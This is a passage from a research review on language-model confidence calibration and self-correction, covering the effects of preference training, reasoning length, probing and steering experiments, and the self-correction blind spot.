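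The stages of instruction tuning can affect the calibration of token probabilities and stated confidence differently. Tan and colleagues measured ECE on trivia questions for the public versions of Olmo 2 7B from each stage. ECE for token probabilities rose from 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.20 after DPO and 0.21 after reinforcement learning, while ECE for stated confidence fell from 0.30 to 0.23 and then 0.21. Tan and colleagues think stated confidence depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, which would explain why its calibration improved while that of the token probabilities got worse.

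Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the opposite for stated confidence. Two models trained on preferences gave mostly high confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, while the same models before that training gave a wider range of scores. To find out why, the researchers gave reward models two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models favoured the high-confidence copy whether the response was good or bad, so a language model trained with them is rewarded for stating high confidence.

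They then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K, a Llama 3 8B model trained with the corrected reward model had an ECE 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained in the standard way. Adding requests for confidence to the training prompts without correcting the reward model worked less well. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes some of the overconfidence in these models.

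That bias concerns wording, so it can't easily explain why the answer probabilities change too. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this change to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched their preferences would favour it 70 to 30. Preference training tends to push the ratio further, until the less popular response gets almost no probability. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. Further fine-tuning on questions with known answers cut the ECE of preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7%. This shows that the miscalibration is reversible, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because such training could improve calibration whatever the cause was.

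The choice of reward in reinforcement learning also affects calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes small models that became overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, and reports good calibration with rewards that followed the Brier score. Most benchmarks, however, give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026), so guessing can't lower a model's score and developers have had little reason to choose rewards that improve calibration.

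Instruction tuning doesn't seem to erase the pretrained model's better-calibrated confidence signal. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from a tuned model's internal states to those of its pretrained version, and confidence computed from the mapped states was nearly as well calibrated as the pretrained model's. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in pretrained models' internal states that tracked confidence. Shifting a tuned model's states along that direction changed its stated confidence in all three model families tested.

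### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models have more opportunity to detect uncertainty before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, GLM-Z1 had an expected calibration error of 0.029, against 0.084 for its counterpart, with nearly equal accuracy. The published figures for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to those for another model, QwQ, in every column, which looks like a copying error. The reasoning models were still better calibrated in most of the other comparisons. Calibration also worsened when the researchers removed backtracking and the exploration of alternatives from the reasoning.

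In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how long a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned before answering. Whenever it stopped early, they added "Wait" and made it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56, close to guessing, with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. On fact questions, the AUROC rose even though accuracy did not. The model became better at ranking its answers but remained badly overconfident about its errors, with confidence in wrong answers still averaging about 80%.

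Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, where four reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Averaged across the two models, going from low to high effort raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose and the ECE rose much more. Extra reasoning cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know, though it can produce more arguments for a wrong guess.

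This account fits both results from Mei and colleagues, but not the improvement Podolak and Verma found on fact questions. The two studies used different measures, and AUROC can rise while ECE gets worse if confidence in right answers increases faster than confidence in wrong ones. They also used different models and very different amounts of reasoning, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Two 2025 papers report how confidence varies with reasoning length, which is a different question. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. But the model was predicting how confident climate experts were in a statement, not its own chance of being right. *Thinking Out Loud* found lower accuracy and lower stated confidence where reasoning ran longer. Hard questions probably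 cause both the long reasoning and the errors, so this result doesn't show how extra reasoning would affect accuracy or confidence on a given question.

Calibration also depends on the type of task. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every solution to a problem and say how complete the list was. On a timetabling task, models with short reasoning had an ECE above 78%. Long reasoning lowered the ECE by at least 18 points, but it stayed above 56% for the open models.

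Pretrained models can become underconfident when they reason. Nakkiran and colleagues found this on mathematics problems. They sampled 50 answers to each problem, and the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

### Results on frontier models

Tests of recent commercial models cover only the tuned versions, so they measure how well calibrated the finished products are but not how tuning changed their calibration. Calibration varies widely between them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for a percentage confidence with each answer to 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 it would have got by guessing and always claiming 25% confidence. Four other models failed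 to beat that baseline.

Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Questions of one kind were unanswerable by design, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day, so the test favours models that readily report low confidence. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high.

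On a benchmark of formal proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found ECEs of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and worse calibration in the other models. At GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so its most confident answers on that task could be trusted.

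The later GPT-5.6 Sol was less well calibrated on a different task. In an audit of question answering by AI agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its answers fell in the top confidence bin, so its stated confidence gives users little help in deciding which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

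Research mathematics gives a harder test, because the model cannot have learned the answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then estimated its chance of settling each one and tried to prove or disprove it. Its estimates were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled.

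## Whether confidence decides which answers get revised

Overconfidence can explain why a model keeps its wrong answers only if confidence affects whether the model revises them. Confidence and revision could be correlated without one causing the other, since a hard question might make a model both less confident and more likely to answer differently the second time. To separate these explanations, researchers have tested whether confidence predicts which answers a model changes, and have altered signals inside models to see whether their behaviour changes.

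### First-order and second-order confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) contrasts two accounts of how people judge their own decisions. In a first-order account, the signal that selects a response also determines confidence in it. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate but related evaluation, much like judging someone else's decision.

Kumaran and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. Suppose a model is asked for the third president and gives James Monroe a probability of 45% and Thomas Jefferson 35%. At temperature zero it answers Monroe. If it checks that answer using only the same probabilities, it has no reason to switch, because Monroe still leads. A second-order evaluation would instead assess how well the finished answer, "James Monroe", fits "third president", and it might favour Jefferson. The researchers compare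 this to the difference between recall and recognition. People who cannot recall a name can often still tell that a suggested one is wrong.

This argument needs qualifying when there are more than two possible answers. With only two, the favourite always has a probability of at least 50%, but with more it can have less, like Monroe's 45%. A first-order system could then correctly judge its answer more likely wrong than right, though it couldn't identify a better one. So a first-order account could still be right even if a model flags some of its errors. To test that account, we need to check whether the answer probabilities explain which errors the model flags.

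First-order signals can also predict correctness quite well. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured confidence as the gap between the scores of the two possible answers. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be right, and errors on easy images had small gaps. Both patterns are expected if the gap reflects the evidence for the answer. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared.

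### What predicts Gemma's verdicts

The trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B tests the two accounts on factual recall. Gemma changed nearly all the wrong answers it had flagged as errors, but only about a quarter of those it had approved. It stated its confidence in each answer before being asked to check it, so the verdict could not have influenced the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues compared how well verbal confidence and answer log-probability predicted the verdicts. Across all answers, log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.668, and adding verbal confidence raised it to 0.832. Among wrong answers, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.737, while log-probability had 0.481, which is no better than guessing. (A table in the same paper gives 0.703 and 0.530, which supports the same conclusion.)

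Log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than verbal confidence did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74), but it didn't predict which errors Gemma would flag. This is good evidence against the simplest first-order account, although log-probability averaged over the answer's tokens is only a rough summary of the signal that produced the answer.

Confidence was related to whether Gemma revised an answer, but neither verbal confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted whether the revision would succeed. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the two measures had AUROCs of 0.524 and 0.531.

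Verbal confidence was also much less informative on another task, in which Gemma had to classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. In the neutral category, the only one where Gemma often changed its answers, verbal confidence predicted its verdicts on wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.567. Revision was still closely associated with the verdicts, as Gemma changed 73% of the errors it had flagged and 0.2% of those it had approved.

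These results are correlational. The revision prompt also included Gemma's earlier Y or N, so part of the link between verdict and revision may come from Gemma staying consistent with that letter. Swapping the letter while keeping the question and answer the same would test this.

### The signal just after the answer

A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token it reads. The activations at a given token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In the verification prompt, a line break comes between the answer and the instruction to check it. The activations at the line break can therefore reflect how well the answer fits the question, but the instruction cannot affect them.

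Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict Gemma's verdict from the activations at this line break. At layer 30 of 62, its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of log-probability, verbal confidence and whether the answer was right. Among wrong answers, the gap was much larger, 0.958 versus 0.715. Gemma's verdict was thus largely predictable before Gemma was asked for it. A classifier given only the words and lengths of the questions and answers did barely better than chance.

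The probe also weakly predicted which revisions would succeed. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe's AUROC was 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the other measures combined. Its AUROC was 0.867 for predicting which errors Gemma would change despite having approved them.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain these results. To estimate how well Gemma knew each answer, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and counted how many were right. After they accounted for this estimate, verbal confidence, log-probability and the verdict, the probe still improved predictions of which answers Gemma would change.

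A probe shows that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether Gemma does, the researchers took 1,000 questions and replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about which answer was being checked. Gemma's sensitivity to errors, d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from that token.

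The reverse test, called ablation, left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average. This changed d′ by at most 0.06. The line break is sufficient to recover most of Gemma's error detection, but not necessary for it. The answer's last token seems to carry much of the same information. Replacing that token's activations at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and replacing the activations at both positions reduced it to 0.31.

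These interventions show that information at the line break can drive the verdict. That information may not be confidence, because the restored activations may also encode which answer Gemma gave. The experiments measured only verdicts, so they didn't test whether the verdict affects revision.

### How a model produces its verbal confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations at the line break after an answer carry confidence specifically. They replaced Gemma's activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one. Gemma's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused only general disruption, so the effect did not come simply from inserting another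 answer's activations.

They also steered Gemma by adding a fixed direction to its activations, the difference between the average activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this direction at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. Steering immediately before the answer had no effect, which suggests that Gemma does not base its rating on the signal that produced the answer.

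Another experiment tested whether Gemma works out its confidence only when a prompt asks for it. The researchers blocked the position where Gemma writes its rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking that position from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Gemma therefore seems to retrieve an evaluation it has already made. With a longer prompt, though, blocking access to the line break had no effect, possibly because the information also travelled through the many words in between.

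Six measures based on log-probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's verbal confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Activations at the line break also contained information about confidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

### What better error detection would gain

The Gemma results give an estimate of how much accuracy depends on detecting errors. In every 1,000 questions, Gemma changes about 76 of the 78 wrong answers it flags and 45 of the 167 wrong answers it approves, or 121 in total. About a third of these changes produce the right answer, which gives 40 corrections. The reported net gain was 3.7 percentage points, or 37 questions. Rounding and a few right answers changed to wrong ones can explain the difference.

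The same calculation works for the replication with Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 3,500 trivia questions:

| Per 1,000 questions | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 245 | 415 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 78 | 206 |
| Wrong answers changed | 121 | 212 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40 | 58 |
| Reported net gain | 37 | 47 |

Suppose Gemma flagged all 245 errors and still changed 97% of them and fixed a third of those it changed. It would change 238 wrong answers and correct 79 of them, about 40 more than it does now. Its final accuracy would rise from 79% to about 83%. The same assumptions also add about 40 corrections for Qwen.

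This estimate assumes that Gemma would not flag any more right answers and that the newly flagged errors would be as easy to fix as the others. Some evidence supports the second assumption, since Gemma's changes succeeded about equally often whether it had flagged the error or approved it. But the approved errors it changed were not a random sample, and the 122 it kept may be harder to fix. If Gemma could fix only one in six of those, perfect detection would add about 20 corrections instead of 40.

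Another experiment suggests that missing knowledge is the main limit on corrections. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma another model's wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. When Gemma changed these answers, the new answer was right 83 to 89% of the time, mainly because Gemma had already answered most of these questions correctly. It approved the planted answers less often when they were less plausible, accepting 31% of the most plausible ones, 11% of clearly wrong ones on the same topic and 2% of unrelated ones. It approved 59% of its own errors on these questions, but this is not a neutral comparison because its own errors are the wrong answers it found most plausible.

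Qwen answered less accurately than Gemma but flagged more of its wrong answers, 49.6% against 30.8% in the paper's direct comparison (Gemma's rounded approval rate of 68% implies 32%). When Qwen changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right only 27.4% of the time, compared with about 34% for Gemma. Qwen also flagged more of its right answers, 5% against Gemma's 2%. The two models had almost the same d′, so Qwen's higher detection rate mostly reflects a weaker bias towards approving answers. The models differ in family as well as size, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

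The case for second-order confidence is weaker in Qwen. Verbal confidence predicted the verdict better than log-probability did among wrong answers (AUROC 0.655 versus 0.534), but log-probability was the better predictor across all answers (0.750 versus 0.703). The interventions gave results similar to Gemma's. Restoring the line break recovered about 70% of the lost d′, but removing its information had little effect on its own.

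Because both models are instruction-tuned, these experiments don't show whether a pretrained model evaluates its answers in the same way.

### Changing the signal to change behaviour

The most direct way to test whether confidence causes a behaviour is to change only the confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this for abstention, where a model declines to answer, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave 500 multiple-choice questions, each with an added option to abstain, to Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

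Steering clearly changed Gemma's behaviour, but it may not have done so by changing confidence in the answer. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where the preference was weak. The direction may therefore partly represent abstaining itself. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering. But that shift almost determines whether Gemma abstains, so the 67% is weak evidence about the cause.

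A later experiment avoids part of this problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, built a steering direction for Gemma 4 31B from confidence ratings collected before the model had the option to abstain. Kumaran then removed the part of the direction that overlapped with log-probability. Steering towards low confidence with the remaining direction still made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

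Abstaining differs from revising, however, because a model can withhold an answer without having a better one, or replace an answer without considering abstention. Yang and Jia come closer to testing revision. They trained a probe to separate right from wrong answers to other trivia questions, and used it to measure what they call a model's internal belief. On the models' own answers, the probe was better at predicting whether a model would take an answer back than whether the answer was right.

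They then steered the activations at the last token of the answer. Pushing them towards "wrong" made all three instruction-tuned models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing them towards "right" reduced retraction to almost zero. This is strong causal evidence that an internal evaluation of an answer can determine whether a model retracts it. The 70% includes both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't mean that steering made the models better at telling them apart.

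In Llama 3.1 8B, part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing after its answer. On questions such as naming a politician born in New York City, it stopped right after the answer 74% of the time without steering. Steering towards "wrong" reduced this to 0.2%, and steering towards "right" raised it to 99%. If the model continues, it may write the politician's actual birthplace and contradict its answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B rarely stopped right after the answer even without steering.

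Yang and Jia counted a retraction whether or not the model then gave the right answer. They distinguish internal belief from uncertainty, which predicted retraction much less well. Their experiment is therefore evidence that a model's evaluation of its answer affects whether it retracts that answer, but not that every measure researchers call confidence does. In a separate test on GSM8K, they steered Llama at the point where it made a mistake in its reasoning, and it went on to reach the right final answer in 20% of cases.

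### Confidence and checking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write words such as "Wait" and then recheck an answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence controls this rechecking in three 32-billion-parameter models. At each point where a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then used the difference in activations between high and low ratings as a steering direction.

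In Qwen 3, steering towards low confidence at a proposed answer raised the probability of a word such as "Wait" by 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22. Averaged over the three models, high-confidence steering from one proposed answer onwards led to about four fewer further proposals and 1,300 fewer tokens, while low-confidence steering led to nearly five more proposals and 2,500 more tokens, with little change in accuracy.

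Checking rarely led to a different answer. Between 84% and 89% of the reasoning texts contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed an answer five to nine times on average in those texts. Confidence in these models seems to affect how long they keep checking more than which answer they give. Without steering, stated confidence was also only weakly correlated with stopping at an answer, with a correlation of 0.15.

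The activations of reasoning models contain information about correctness that the models don't fully use. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's intermediate answers were correct. AUROCs were mostly above 0.7 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but they often fell when the type of task changed. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's score was high enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The probe worked considerably worse on an instruction-tuned model without long reasoning.

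*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that the confidence models state during their reasoning rarely reflects their errors. The models did respond when the experimenters inserted confidence ratings at the site of an error. A low rating can therefore influence what a model writes next, but models seldom produce one when they make an error.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

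So far, "confidence" has meant an estimate of whether an answer is right. Kumaran questions whether verbal confidence is mainly such an estimate. In Kumaran's experiment, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then later chose whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Verbal confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Answer log-probability predicted both about equally well.

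A difference like this could arise even if verbal confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence will predict the decision almost perfectly but will often fail to predict whether the answer is correct. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probability could explain. In the four models without long reasoning, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold (median AUROC 0.64) but not which answers were right (0.49).

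Gemma 4's activations showed the same contrast. Just after the model answered, and before it was offered the choice to withhold the answer, a probe predicted whether it would withhold it with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

If a high confidence rating partly reflects the model's tendency to keep its answer, then the same internal state may both produce the rating and keep the model from revising. In that case, lowering the ratings would not be enough to improve revision, because the internal state would also have to depend more on whether the answer is right.

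### Training on confidence alone

Training offers another way to test the link between confidence and checking. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned two small models to state their confidence accurately. For each GSM8K training question, they sampled ten solutions and used the share that were right as the target confidence. If seven were right, the target was 70%. The training applied only to the stated confidence, which came after the answer, and included no examples of checking.

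The models nevertheless began to check their work after training. About 20% of Llama 3.2 3B's solutions contained self-verification, up from under 1.5%. Solutions with low stated confidence were longer and included more checking. On GSM8K, Llama's expected calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.06 and its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. On MATH-500, a harder set it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. The other model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, gained less than two points of accuracy on each benchmark. Although the paper labels the starting models "pre-trained", both are instruction-tuned.

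When Jang and colleagues replaced the confidence labels with random ones, Llama lost most of its accuracy gain on GSM8K, and its solutions became much shorter again. This suggests that the content of the labels mattered, not just the extra training. It doesn't show that low confidence triggered the checking in any particular solution. The model gave its confidence rating only after finishing each solution, and hard problems could lead to both longer solutions and lower ratings.

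## Whether a model defends an answer because it is its own

A model might keep a wrong answer because the answer is its own, or because it would accept that answer from anyone. To find out which, an experimenter has to present the same error each time and change only who appears to have written it. If a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message, missing knowledge can't explain why it leaves the same error in its own reply.

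### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this test on 14 instruction-tuned models without long reasoning. In one condition, Tsui wrote the error into the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. In the other, the user's message contained the same error and the model replied in a new turn. The errors came from three sets:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as C for "What letter comes after A?"
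- 1,313 GSM8K problems with a worked solution into which GPT-4.1 had put one mistake
- 448 harder mathematics problems with a faulty solution that a language model had actually produced

A model succeeded if it still reached the right final answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

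Llama 3.1 8B answered 65.2% of the GSM8K problems correctly when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is the proportional drop in accuracy, 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot across all 14 models and three sets was 64.5%.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the absolute difference in accuracy is small. On the hardest set, Llama's accuracy was 18.1% in one condition and 2.0% in the other, a gap of 16 percentage points that gives a blind spot of 89%.

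Tsui tested only two commercial models, because most do not let an experimenter write the start of a reply. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's turn but only 42.7% of those in its own.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. The average accuracies were:

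| Set | Error in model's turn | Same, plus "Wait" | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models clearly could have corrected many of these errors. Every inserted answer was wrong, though, so the test measures something like a Critique Score with no matching Confidence Level. A word that made models change right answers just as often would do equally well on it.

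### Ownership or layout

Moving the error to the user's turn changes its apparent author and also requires the model to reply. When the error is in its own turn, the model can stop without correcting it, as in Tsui's "1 + 1" example. Yang and Jia found that stopping early explained part of Llama 3.1 8B's failure to retract answers, and adding "Wait" prevents the model from stopping there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate attribution from position and limits the claim to "conversational role".

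In all five conditions of *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked the model to check for errors when a wrong claim appeared in its own earlier reasoning. In four of the conditions, the researchers also repeated the claim word for word in a user message (with or without "Wait"), as tool output, or in a block of stored memory. Repeating the claim under one of these outside labels raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected it by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics, the rate rose from 0% to 87% with the memory block but only to 3% with the tool output.

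Repeating the claim may itself account for some of this, because it isolates the claim just before the request to check. None of the five conditions repeats the claim in the model's own turn. In a further test on Qwen2.5 72B, Chen and colleagues varied the markers around the claim and attributed part of the increase to setting the claim apart and part to the role label. Each combination used only 30 problems, so the individual percentages are rough.

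Their measure also counts only explicit rejections. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the earlier mistake, so more explicit rejections did not necessarily mean more right answers.

The effect is much smaller for errors that models make on their own. Tsui took mathematical and factual errors that three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and failed to correct, and presented them in the user's turn. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch, although some successes may come from a lucky second attempt. Gemma also approved most of its wrong trivia answers, even when a separate prompt asked it to check them.

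We can therefore infer little from the 64.5% figure about how many everyday errors a change of label would fix. The type of error probably matters. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction, and an off-by-one answer to a trivial question is a very shallow error. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) moves the review to a fresh session to try to avoid the blind spot, but does not measure whether the blind spot disappears.

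### Training text without corrections

Tsui attributes this to instruction-tuning data, which rarely includes mistakes that the writer then corrects. People who write or rate example responses prefer polished ones. To test this explanation, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight training datasets. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median response contained none, and the 95th percentile was at most one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning texts are much longer, which accounts for some of the difference.

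Fine-tuning provides more direct evidence for the training-data explanation. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning texts, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and its average blind spot fell by 76%. Most of this was real improvement. On GSM8K, accuracy with the error in the model's turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy with the error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also made the blind spot look smaller. However, the texts also trained the model to reason at greater length, which may explain some of the gain.

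Reasoning models had small blind spots, and sometimes negative ones. Qwen3 14B can run with or without long reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, the share of errors in its own turn that it overcame rose from 11.7% without reasoning to 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" in the non-reasoning mode raised accuracy to 86.8%. Tsui calls the non-reasoning versions "base models", but they are instruction-tuned. Tsui did not test pretrained models, so it is unclear whether instruction tuning creates the blind spot or fails to remove it.

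Tsui also steered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B along the direction that separates the two conditions, and both models corrected more errors in their own turns. On GSM8K, the strongest steering raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, while steering in a random direction reached only 2.8%. Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, which suggests that the direction partly represents the layout of the conversation. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that such words are associated with reconsideration in pretraining text.

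### A mathematical model of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a text. If hₜ is the model's internal state at token t, the matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in the previous state changes hₜ. The product of these matrices over all the tokens is a matrix F, which describes how an early disturbance affects the state at the end of the text.

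The spectral radius ρ is the size of F's largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly shrinks every disturbance towards zero. If it is above 1, some disturbances grow. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem states that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error that never fades keeps making its own continuation look probable. The theorem assumes that

- the matrices Jₜ have bounded size
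- each state equals the previous token's state plus a smooth update
- the largest eigenvalue of F occurs only once

A fourth assumption, that training steps are bounded, serves a separate theorem about reinforcement learning.

Another theorem concerns words such as "Wait". It gives each word a sensitivity κ, the size of the disturbance it causes relative to the size of the state plus the disturbance, and states that the word triggers correction exactly when

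κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The paper estimates κ at about 0.243 for "Wait". This is above the threshold at ρ = 0.95, which is 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026, so "Wait" should remove the blind spot. But under the main theorem, there is no blind spot at ρ = 0.95. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the paper estimates ρ at 1.22 and 1.31, which makes the threshold negative, and it calls the threshold "vacuous" once ρ reaches 1. The proof also derives the condition that κ must be below the threshold, then reverses it without a valid reason.

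The assumptions are also doubtful. These models are transformers, in which the running sum of updates passes from layer to layer at a single token. Later tokens receive information from earlier ones through attention, so the second assumption does not describe how the models work. The proof also treats an outside error as text and a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state, but Tsui inserted both as text.

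Petrova and Vejsiu report blind spots above 60% in the two models with ρ above 1 and below 10% in two reasoning models with ρ below 1. These models also differ in many other ways, so the figures show at most a correlation. The theory does not explain the blind spot or why "Wait" reduces it.

### Recovery from errors in mid-solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment and reached a more favourable conclusion. They stopped each model after the first 100 tokens of a solution, had Llama 3.1 405B introduce one error into this opening, and let the model continue as if nothing had happened. In a second version, all the models continued openings written by Llama 3.1 405B. The accuracies for five of the seven models on GSM8K were:

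| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in Llama 405B's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Silver and colleagues call this self-correction "robust", although most of the models lost more than half their accuracy. Their results conflict with Tsui's less than the titles suggest. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on GSM8K problems with an error in the model's own turn. The two models reached the right answer 27.5% and 58.0% of the time in Tsui's test, an average of about 43%, and averaged about 42% in Silver's. The main difference is that Tsui compares this accuracy with the 88% that models averaged when the error was in the user's turn, while Silver and colleagues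 had no such condition and emphasise that models recover at all.

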